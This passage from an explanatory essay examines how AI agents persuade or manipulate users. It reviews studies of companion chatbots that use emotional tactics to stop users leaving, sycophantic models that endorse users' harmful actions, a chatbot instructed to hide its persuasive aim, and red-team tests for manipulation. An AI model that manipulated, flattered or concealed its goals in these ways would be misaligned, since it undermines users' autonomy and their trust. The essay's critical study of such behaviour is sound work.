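One likely reason for the disagreement is that the experiments personalised their arguments in different ways. An investor who values stability has a reason to prefer one stock over another, so an argument that stresses stability is relevant to her choice. Comparing flood barriers with watering cans tells a keen gardener nothing more about the barriers, and he may find it patronising. Awareness of the personalisation does not seem to explain the disagreement, since participants noticed it in both experiments.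 The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the effect of the type of personalisation needs a direct test.

Both experiments limited what the AI could do, which made their results clearer. The flood-barrier assistant drew on prewritten arguments and followed a template, and the stock adviser kept to a set sequence. The experiments show what happens when a model rephrases or reframes arguments it has been given to suit a particular person. An agent that chooses its own arguments might use personal information better, or might make things up about the person.

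Simulations give more favourable results. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had ten language models try to persuade simulated clients, and found that giving the models the clients' profiles raised performance by 18.24% on average. But the researchers had also used those profiles to define the clients' characters, so the persuader was in effect reading part of its listener's instructions. A real person's age, job and hobbies predict far less about what will convince them.

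Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that, in experiments on charitable giving, changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated. Likewise, the agent that sounded convincing to the 27 people who rated the physiotherapy dialogues may not be the one that would get them to the session.

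### Missing comparisons

None of the three experiments by Vonschallen and colleagues included a scripted agent as a comparison group. The 51 people in the preliminary study for *Knowledge is power?* did talk to one, but that study was meant to test the questionnaires and choose tasks. It had different participants and five tasks instead of three, and participants were not randomly assigned to scripted or generative versions. The results therefore show that people moved resources after talking with generative agents, but not that they would have moved fewer after talking with a scripted one. A good script might have done better, since it would have avoided errors such as recommending smoothies that were not on the menu.

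A control group that talked to an agent about an unrelated topic would be just as useful. In their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group talk to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so any change in that group's opinions could not have come from the persuasive arguments. If Charlie had talked to some participants about the weather before they divided their hours again, the researchers could have subtracted that group's shift from the 8.6%.

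The language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Vonschallen and colleagues argue that using a small model should not have reduced the effects much, because research had found that larger models are only slightly more persuasive. But that research tested single written messages. In a conversation, a stronger model might keep better track of what the user has said and follow its instructions more closely. It might therefore have invented fewer facts, and it might also have kept arguing with participants 9 and 10.

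Most of these experiments measured an effect within minutes of a single session, whereas a robot in a care home would meet the same patient every week. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset could help to show how influence develops over time. It covers 770 people who each had four weekly conversations with one of four language models. That is still a short acquaintance, and each conversation was fixed at ten turns. Patients can ask a robot to leave when they tire of its arguments, but researchers have not yet measured how often people do this.

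## When an agent's persuasion respects or undermines autonomy

Suppose Nadia has inherited €60,000. She could pay down her mortgage, which has a 4% annual interest rate, or invest in a fund that her bank sells. The bank has instructed the generative agent in its app to persuade customers to buy the fund. Nadia talks with the agent for twenty minutes and then buys. Whether the decision was her own depends on how the agent persuaded her.

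She can decide autonomously with help from others. As McKenna points out, people owe much of what they know to others, and most could not think most issues through without help. If the agent mentions that her mortgage has an early repayment fee, and she looks it up and finds it too high, the agent has persuaded her, but she has still decided for a reason of her own. To decide this way, she has to understand and weigh the reason, find out what else bears on the decision, and be free to say no. *The Autonomous Mind* also treats control over one's own attention as central to mental autonomy.

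One test is whether Nadia would stand by her decision after learning how the agent had influenced her. Finding out about the bank's instruction might annoy her, but the repayment fee would still be in her contract. If she bought because the agent falsely hinted that the offer was about to close, her reason for buying would be gone once she learned the truth.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

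El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Both definitions concern the output and its likely effect, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether software has intentions.

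Persuasion that uses only true statements can respect or undermine autonomy. Suppose the agent correctly tells Nadia that the fund has returned 6% a year on average, but leaves out an annual charge of 1.5%. The fund then seems to earn her €1,200 a year more than paying down the mortgage would save, when the real difference is about €300 and comes with the risk of a loss. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that can make an AI system persuasive, but they do not specify how much a speaker may leave out before selecting facts becomes misrepresentation.

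El-Sayed and colleagues also separate the harm in the process of persuasion from the harm in its outcome. Someone might use good arguments to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal when neither knows the child is allergic to an ingredient. The outcome is bad, but nobody has interfered with the parent's judgement. Conversely, Nadia might make a fortune from a fund she was tricked into buying. They concentrate on the process, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Counting calories, for example, may help one user and harm another who is already underweight.

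The difficult part of their definition is the exploitation of mental shortcuts, because everyone relies on them. Trusting a pharmacist is a shortcut, and usually a good one. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that emotions are not always a distraction. If Nadia would lie awake whenever share prices fell, that is a reason for her not to buy the fund, and an agent that brings it up helps her think. Philosophers have tried to work out what else makes an appeal to feelings or habits manipulative.

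### Hidden influence, trickery and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, say that manipulators influence a person's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. Their account explains why people feel used when they discover they were manipulated. It also fits the missing charge, since the agent's tactic works only while Nadia does not notice it. But Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. When a father sighs that he will just spend Christmas alone, his daughter may see exactly what he is doing and change her plans anyway.

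The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulation is a kind of trickery that leads people into a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or giving a reason too much or too little weight. On this account, the father manipulates his daughter if he makes her feel guiltier than she should, whether or not she notices. The account requires some standard for how much a reason should weigh, and people often disagree about that, for example about how much a 6% average return should count for someone who hates risk.

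Klenk's own account looks at how the influencer chose the method. A manipulator wants a certain effect and does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but later preferred "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. In one of his examples, a person shares fake news to show which group they belong to. They need not want anyone to believe the story, since its truth has nothing to do with why they shared it.

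All three accounts condemn the omission of the fund's charge. They disagree about a case in which the agent gives Nadia a true, complete and fairly weighted reason, but uses it only because software ranked it, out of a dozen possible replies, as the most likely to produce a sale. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar selection method in their political experiments. On Noggle's account, nobody has manipulated Nadia, because she makes no mistake. On Klenk's account, the method is manipulative because it would have selected a misleading reply if that had scored higher. Noggle's account seems better suited to judging a single reply, and Klenk's to judging how an operator or developer built the agent.

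### Undisclosed goals and chatbots that discourage leaving

People treat advice differently when they know what the adviser wants. If Nadia knows about the bank's instruction, she has a reason to ask about charges, which she may not think to do if she believes the guidance is neutral. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* distinguishes persuading from informing by the communicator's intentions and by whether the message pushes in one direction, neither of which is necessarily visible in a single sentence.

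Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, provide some of the best evidence on this. Many of these companies earn more when users stay longer, through advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers classified the chatbots' replies to the goodbye.

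In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' criteria. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A public benefit corporation runs the sixth app, Flourish, to support users' wellbeing. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app does not have to behave this way.

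De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies or a neutral one and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

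| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

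Promising one more thing kept people in the conversation longest without making them want to leave the app. They stayed out of curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received this promise did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than the control group did. The tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

People recognised the clingy reply as manipulative, yet they sent four times as many messages after it as after a plain goodbye. This is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could answer that many of these people were resisting. Anger helped to explain the extra messages, though not the extra time people spent in the chat, and some participants wrote back only to complain.

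The increase also sounds more dramatic than it is, because hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye. The researchers did not test a harmless remark that also calls for an answer, such as "Before you go, did you take your keys?" They also told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody was leaving for their own reasons, such as going to bed or catching a train. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations from three other sources contained a farewell, although the share was higher in long ones, so a chatbot that reacts to farewells would miss most departures.

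The audit also does not show that the companies planned these replies. Users create many of the characters on some of the apps, and a language model could have learned possessive behaviour from fiction. Users cannot tell whether a plea to stay comes from a business goal, a character description or the model's training.

Knowing the goal seems to offer some protection. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to stay because they were curious. Nadia probably realises that a bank wants to sell its own products, but she wouldn't know from this that the agent had a figure for the annual charge and left it out.

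### One-sided knowledge and endless answers

The bank may have years of Nadia's transactions, while she knows almost nothing about the agent. If the bank's records show that she once sold all her shares during a market fall, the agent could warn her that the fund may not suit her, or it could wait to recommend the fund until prices are rising and she feels brave. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself. Someone with a history of burnout should hear reasons for taking a break that other people might not need. But the same information makes manipulation easier, for example by showing which users are anxious enough to respond to frightening messages.

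The clearest evidence is the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which personalised arguments changed more people's rankings than standard arguments did. Any ranking was defensible, so the adviser did not necessarily lead people into a mistake. But the researchers had chosen the adviser's ranking in advance, so people who thought it had found the best stocks for someone like them were wrong about why it recommended those stocks.

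Other experiments found that personalisation had little effect or even backfired, so knowing about a user does not give an agent reliable control. An adviser who knows nothing about a client can also give bad advice. Nadia can show a leaflet to her sister, but she cannot compare the agent's arguments with those it would have used on a customer who was calmer about money.

An agent can also keep answering for as long as Nadia keeps objecting. Late in the evening, she might raise five objections, get five fluent replies and give in because she cannot think of a sixth, even though the case has not convinced her. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that an argument in technical language the listener cannot understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Twenty understandable arguments could be manipulative in a similar way if they arrive faster than anyone could check them.

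When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to short, slow replies, it lost its advantage over expert debaters, so the amount it could write mattered. The researchers did not test whether people gave in because they were tired. Good doctors also answer objections, and if Nadia has misunderstood how the fund works, she is better off with an agent that can explain it a third time. Whether the agent respects her autonomy depends on whether she can stop, check a claim and come back the next day without losing anything.

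### Flattery and warmth

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring it in 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When people asked for advice, the models endorsed what they had done or planned to do 48% more often than human respondents did. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included forging a former supervisor's signature.

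To test how this affects people, the researchers had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed their behaviour and the other criticised it. Those who talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The differences were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in such a conflict and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those with a sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

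Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Flattery can weaken autonomy in this way even when the user enjoys it, because the user hears fewer considerations that count against them. Participants nevertheless often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They trusted these models more than the critical ones and were 13% more inclined to use them again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

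Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with criticism, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The human judgements of the Reddit posts came from strangers, and friends who hear only one side of a quarrel might be nearly as uncritical as the models.

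Encouragement can help people, and praise can be deserved. If Nadia's agent compliments her for asking about charges, the compliment may lead her to ask more questions. A compliment becomes a problem when it replaces an answer. In the study by Vonschallen and colleagues, agents that gave more compliments were more persuasive, but perhaps only because they complimented people who already agreed.

Warmth also influences people through their habit of being polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which participants answered one of Jessie's manipulative replies. About 43% of these participants were polite in their answers, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person whom Jessie had tried to restrain offered to talk again after eight that evening. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that a system that builds rapport always risks deceiving people, because it suggests feelings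 that the system does not have. They add that people are also more receptive to good arguments from someone they trust.

People can feel controlled by an agent even when its manner is friendly. In Seo's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of Conversational Delivery Styles on Perceived Autonomy during Collaborative Ideation*, 20 pairs of students brainstormed with a Pepper robot that was either warm or assertive. Those with the warm robot felt slightly more controlled (2.43 versus 2.03 on a five-point scale), apparently because it kept talking when they paused to think. The sample was small and the result borderline (*p* = 0.050), so this is only weak evidence that timing can matter more than tone.

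### Invented facts and growing reliance

When an agent invents a fact, the user can reason well and still reach a conclusion that has no support. Suppose the agent falsely tells Nadia that the fund has never lost money over any five-year period. She may weigh the claim carefully, but it gives her no real evidence about the fund. McKenna compares AI persuaders to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who, unlike a liar, is indifferent to what is true. If a language model has no mental states, it literally cannot care what is true, and it can argue on request that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine.

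False claims did not seem to make the AI more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, so an operator could probably remove them without losing much influence. McKenna responds to the broader worry about AI's reliability by pointing out that people also lie and make mistakes, so listening to AI would be irrational only if it were clearly less reliable than human sources. This is a fair comparison between sources, but it does not tell Nadia whether the claim about five-year periods is true. She has to check it, and a persuasive conversation gives her little reason to stop and do so.

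Reliance affects autonomy more slowly. If Nadia asks the agent about every financial decision, she may get less practice at comparing options and hear from fewer people who disagree with it. McKenna considers a pessimistic version of this idea, in which people leave building and testing arguments to AI until they can no longer do it themselves. He is undecided, because nobody has explained step by step why having summaries and ready-made arguments would make people stop thinking.

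The evidence on reliance is also thinner than the evidence on flattery. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return after a single exchange, not whether they did or how their judgement changed. According to De Freitas and colleagues, Replika users described something like grief when the company removed its erotic role-play feature. This shows that people can become attached to a companion, but not that attachment makes them reason less well. De Freitas and colleagues also note that companions can relieve loneliness. Long-term reliance can be compatible with autonomy. For example, a person can rely on a good accountant for decades and remain autonomous, provided that she could question the accountant's advice or find another one.

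### Persuasion that supports autonomy

An agent can also leave people better able to decide. A leaflet about the fund has to be short and written for everyone, so it may not explain what happens if Nadia needs her money back after two years. She can ask the agent about this, and she can ask it for the strongest case against the fund, which a human salesperson might be reluctant to give. Whether she gets a frank answer depends on how the bank has instructed the agent.

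People often want to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues point to the demand for coaching, weight management and help with learning new skills. Suppose Nadia decides to save €300 a month and asks the agent to argue with her whenever she wants to skip a payment. In March, it can use her own reasons by reminding her of what she said in January. It should also accept that a broken boiler is a good reason to skip a month.

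Counsellors use a similar method, called motivational interviewing, to draw out a person's own reasons for change. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* discusses the objection that this can be manipulative too. If a counsellor encourages every remark that favours one outcome, and not only those that reflect the person's core values, good reasons against that outcome may seem less important. Defenders reply that the method does not always work, even for skilled counsellors, which suggests that it depends on motivation people already have. But the article acknowledges that even if some people resist, others may still be manipulated. An agent would face the same difficulty, since it may not know enough about someone's values to tell a lasting aim from a passing remark.

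The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have the listener's interests at heart. This would help explain why propaganda and advertising usually have small effects. Drawing on Mercier's work, McKenna doubts that AI will ever become vastly more persuasive than humans.

The experiments only partly support this argument. People who recognized Jessie's tactics were less curious to hear more, as one would expect if they were vigilant. But the participants who trusted an AI's advice less than a human's were influenced just as much by its flattery. Vigilance may work less well against flattery because flattery does not make it obvious that the speaker wants something.

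### Why sound arguments can be a problem at scale

Mitchell and Douglas argue that even persuasion by reasons alone can have some of the features that can make influence wrong. They list five: influence may interfere with a person's autonomy, lead the person into a mistake, treat them as less than an equal, harm them, or come from someone who has no business trying to influence them. Many philosophers, by contrast, would see no problem if the bank's agent made no false claims, mentioned the annual charge and never flattered anyone, because rational persuasion leaves people to make up their own minds.

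One of their examples, from the philosopher Claudia Mills, is a politician who visits a conservative neighbourhood with high unemployment. He talks about his plans to create jobs and does not mention that he supports gay rights. Everything he says may be true and relevant, but his listeners get a misleading idea of what he stands for. Mitchell argues separately that anyone who chooses which arguments each audience sees is liable to mislead them, even if they use only rational persuasion.

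A politician can give perhaps ten versions of a speech, and a journalist can compare them. An agent selling an investment fund could give each of 100,000 customers a different pitch in a private conversation, which would make the pitches harder to compare. It might tell cautious customers about the fund's government bonds and ambitious ones about its technology shares. Both descriptions could be accurate, but each would give customers a distorted picture of the fund.

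In *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, Marin (2024) blames the online environment for making rational persuasion wrongful. Someone who looks online for a healthier diet finds reasons on several sides and cannot judge which are stronger. Marin says a minor circumstance, such as which side the person reads first, may then determine what they choose. A conversation with an agent avoids the noise of social media, but the agent's operator can decide which side comes first and whether the others appear at all.

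McKenna worries mainly about society as a whole. People cannot think of every argument for themselves, so they depend on what he calls a marketplace of arguments, supplied by friends, newspapers, universities and others. Ideally, this gives them a representative sample of the good arguments on each side. AI could distort the sample even if it is no more persuasive than a human, because it produces arguments quickly and cheaply, and because only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models.

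Imagine that a town is about to vote on a new bypass, and that 50 residents campaign on each side. A construction company then deploys an agent that argues for the bypass in 10,000 conversations with voters. Its arguments are all sound, but the town has now heard one side far more often than the other. McKenna cites John Stuart Mill's warning that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. A voter could ask the agent for the arguments against the bypass, but she would first have to suspect that they were worth hearing.

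The claim about a few companies needs some qualification, because several of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are open-weight. Anyone can download and run these models, so the bypass's opponents could deploy an agent too. They would still need a way to reach voters, and the town might then have two agents arguing while the 100 residents struggled to be heard. McKenna also doubts that rules about acceptable uses would end the conflict. People who distrust a vaccine will distrust an agent that argues for it, however good its arguments, because they reject the aim.

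### An agent that argues for whatever the user favours least

Vonschallen and colleagues instructed their agents to argue for whichever option a participant had chosen least. Suppose a woman planning her week gives cardio one hour out of six. The agent tells her that cardio is good for the heart and suggests adding two hours. If she had neglected flexibility instead, the agent would have recommended that just as confidently.

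El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions depend more on what the agent says than on its instruction. The point about the heart is a relevant fact, so that reply is rational persuasion, whereas an invented statistic about cardio would not be. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that is hidden and exploits a weakness. She doesn't know about the rule, but an ordinary argument about health exploits no weakness. Some of the agents also had participants' answers to questions about how readily they conform. An agent that used these answers to put more pressure on the most compliant people would meet both conditions.

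On Noggle's account, the woman may be making a less obvious mistake. She may assume that the agent looked at her plan and found too little cardio in it, when it would have objected to almost any plan. She can be right about the benefits of cardio and still give the recommendation more weight than it deserves. On Klenk's account, the rule is suspect because it fixes the agent's conclusion regardless of whether there are good reasons for it. The agent resembles McKenna's sophist, who will argue for any side a client requests.

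This agent is less worrying than the bank's in that it does not move a whole population towards one product or party. It pushes people in different directions depending on where they started. But it would nudge everyone towards dividing things more evenly, including people with good reasons not to, such as a runner whose doctor has told her to rest.

Most of these objections would weaken if the agent announced its rule at the start. Teachers and debating partners often argue for a view they do not hold, and their listeners benefit because they know this. If the woman knew the agent's rule, she could treat its arguments as the case for an option she might have overlooked, and decide whether a healthier heart is worth two more hours a week.

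## Ways to protect the user's choice

Besides disclosing what its agent is arguing for, an operator can take precautions before the conversation and check the results afterwards. Suppose a care home buys a robot to take residents to physiotherapy, and Marta, who is 85, often refuses to go. The home has to decide what information about her the robot may use, when it must stop asking, and who will check what it said.

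### What the agent knows beforehand

In their paper on the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, Vonschallen and colleagues suggest restricting an agent's access to some information about the user and the context to help prevent manipulation. If the robot has no record that Marta dreads becoming a burden to her daughter, it cannot exploit that fear unless she mentions it. The evidence is indirect. In *Knowledge is power?*, agents were more persuasive when they had information about the user, so withholding it should make them less persuasive. However, agents without it still picked up personal details from the conversation. Withholding a guide to persuasion techniques probably has even less effect, because the model's training text already covered them.

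The same data can also make advice safer. A nurse can see that Marta is frail, but a robot may need to be told. With her health record, it could avoid recommending an exercise that might injure her. Vonschallen, Zumthor and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Persuasive Generative Social Robots in Eldercare*, interviewed caregivers and therapists about a robot for a Swiss care home. They concluded that knowing a resident's biography, emotions and health status would allow the robot to personalise its persuasion. If it knows that Marta feels dizzy in the mornings, it can offer her an afternoon session, but it can also use that knowledge to approach her when she feels too unwell to argue.

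The home could try to separate these uses by keeping the health record from the model that composes the arguments. A second program would have the record but could only block unsuitable suggestions. In their study of tutoring robots, Vonschallen and colleagues propose a related arrangement, in which a second language model adjusts how assertive the robot is. They did not test it, and a second model can also make mistakes.

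Withholding facts about the topic from an agent is usually a bad idea. In the physiotherapy dialogues, agents offered adjusted sessions without any information that such sessions existed. Giving them a timetable and a list of available therapies would prevent some of these errors. All twelve students and lecturers in the tutoring study wanted accurate information, and two students wanted the robot to ask before it searched the internet. But an agent with accurate documents can still be unfair if it leaves out facts such as the annual charge on Nadia's fund.

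An operator can also set limits in an agent's instructions. In the physiotherapy dialogues, Vonschallen and colleagues found three instances of medical advice, including advice to use cool packs for the knee and drink fluids for the flu. The care home could instruct its robot to call a nurse whenever a resident mentions pain. El-Sayed and colleagues consider instructions a cheap and simple safeguard, but a fragile one. It is often unclear why a prompt produced a particular reply, so failures are hard to fix.

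*Teachy Mini*, by Vonschallen, Kaufmann and colleagues, tested several of these measures together. Twenty-four people learned about research methods with one of two tutoring robots. One robot followed requirements from the interviews, such as basing its explanations on the course slides. Participants judged it significantly more responsible than the other, but acceptance, motivation and learning did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and it did not measure whether users made freer decisions.

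The last precaution is consent. Three of the people interviewed about tutoring robots said that students should give informed consent before a robot processes their data, and should be able to refuse. One lecturer wanted the robot to collect data only for a defined purpose. Vonschallen and colleagues recommend storing the data locally and letting students edit it. However, consenting to data use is different from consenting to persuasion. Marta might share her life story because she enjoys talking about it, without expecting the robot to use her years as a keen hiker to persuade her to get out of bed. The home would have to ask for her consent to both. If she has dementia, a relative may be able to consent on her behalf, but that protects her interests more than her choice.

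### Three attempts, and the right to end the conversation

Vonschallen and colleagues report the caregivers' rule as three attempts at persuasion before giving up, none of which may risk physical harm. But they also describe good care practice as making "at least three persuasion attempts". A maximum of three would prevent the robot from asking Marta a fourth time, whereas a minimum of three would require it to keep trying after her first two refusals.

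Some persistence may be justified, since a resident who at first refuses therapy may later be glad she went. But the rule comes from people whose job includes getting residents to therapy. One student in the tutoring study wanted a robot to try "once or twice" and then accept the answer.

The rule also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the agents' greeting in the physiotherapy dialogues counted, they had used up all three attempts before the patient mentioned her knee, and the 11 agents that went on to suggest an adjusted session broke the rule. If the greeting did not count, they had one attempt left, and the question is whether an adjusted session could have hurt her. The home also has to decide when the count resets, because a robot that starts again every morning could ask Marta 21 times a week.

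Pepper's language model did not consistently follow its instruction to keep arguing. Ordinary software can count persuasion attempts more reliably, but it still has to recognise a refusal. "Maybe after lunch" could be a polite no or a real offer, and the count will be wrong if the robot misinterprets it.

Users also need a way to end a persuasion attempt themselves. Three students said they should be able to interrupt a tutoring robot and shut it down at any time. This is harder for someone who cannot easily leave the room or reach the switch, so a care robot also needs a command that makes it leave. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one resident thought a robot should come in so that the resident could see who was there, while another said it should not enter without permission. The study also describes being unable to insist on returning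 alone after therapy as a loss of control.

Users should be able to end a session with a button that works regardless of the model's reply. Several companion chatbots answered a goodbye with a reason to stay, so if users can leave only by telling the agent, it gets another chance to persuade them. The interviews show that people want such control, but not how often they would use it or whether it would improve their decisions.

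### Disclosing the AI and its aim

The simplest disclosure is to tell people that the words come from an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

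The label gave many readers new information, since only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. Readers were apparently persuaded by the arguments regardless of who had made them. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label might matter more for messages that sound personal.

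People who talk with an AI usually already know that it is one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of participants who had talked with a language model correctly judged that their adviser was an AI. An AI seems able to persuade people whether or not they believe it is human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when participants took the AI for a human.

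Disclosing the agent's aim has a larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which had no information about what participants had been told. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

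Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points without disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when participants also saw the instructions. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not leave early. On average, they wrote slightly more messages than the group without disclosure.

Most operators would not publish a card like this one. It told participants that the chatbot had been told to conceal its purpose, which is itself a good reason to distrust it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested disclosure of the aim, the method and the concealment only together. A bank that told Nadia only "this assistant recommends our own funds" might see a much smaller effect. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before, and required everyone to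 complete two rounds of conversation. Outside a study, some people would close the chat as soon as they read the card, and others would stop noticing it after a few weeks.

Participants who shifted less did not necessarily make better decisions. If the chatbot's evidence was sound, some may have dismissed it because of its source. Researchers could test whether disclosure supports autonomy by having an agent present both accurate and misleading arguments and measuring whether disclosure helps people tell them apart. A notice that makes Marta doubt everything the robot tells her about physiotherapy would reduce the robot's influence without helping her judge the treatment's benefits.

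Disclosure can also fail when it labels the product but not the persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two shopping experiments with 2,012 participants in which AI agents steered people towards sponsored products. "Sponsored" labels did not make the persuasion easy to recognise. Shoppers may have noticed the label on the product without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

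In *Sensed but Not Told*, participants learned halfway through that the chatbot had been adapting to measurements of their bodies. They then rated it less persuasive, but their attitudes changed as much as before. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity may explain part of the change in ratings.

Most of these studies measured opinions. In their experiments on petitions and donations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, but the least effective for changing behaviour. A disclosure that halves the change in opinion may therefore have a larger or smaller effect on what people do.

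### Reviewing conversations and testing for manipulation

After the conversation, the care home can read a transcript to check whether the robot made a fourth attempt, invented a therapy or mentioned Marta's daughter. The transcript would also include everything Marta said, and the people interviewed about robots in elder care wanted the robots to keep residents' conversations confidential. The home could limit access to a few reviewers and tell residents about it, but it cannot check the transcripts and also promise complete confidentiality.

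Some manipulation doesn't show in a single transcript. To notice that the bank's agent was tailoring its pitch to each customer, reviewers would have to compare conversations, or run a simulated customer through the app twice, changing only how anxious she sounds.

When there are too many conversations for people to read, operators may use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google unit, has trained classifiers to detect techniques such as fearmongering and alienation. These classifiers can filter an agent's replies or help train a model to avoid such techniques. Reviewers still have to check many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and a classifier catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag about 540 conversations, of which only one in twelve is manipulative.

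Developers can also look for manipulation before they release a model. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke it. In OpenAI's game Make Me Say, one model tries to get another, which plays a human, to say a secret word without arousing its suspicion. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, planned tests in which a model would try to persuade people to download a harmless fake virus. Such tests are difficult to design because participants who expect a trick are more careful than usual. Human raters can also miss manipulation or even reward it, for instance when a model flatters them. Users who enjoy an agent's praise are likewise unlikely to report it.

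The leading developers treat the risk differently. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. The company has since tested for such manipulation in the experiments with information cards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

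Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that operators may not use Claude to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency. It also says that Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These rules come closest to protecting someone like Nadia, because selling her an overpriced fund would fall far below Google DeepMind's threshold of severe harm. But the constitution only describes how Claude should behave, and testing is needed to find out how often it behaves that way.

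### What the EU AI Act prohibits and requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. A system falls under the main ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

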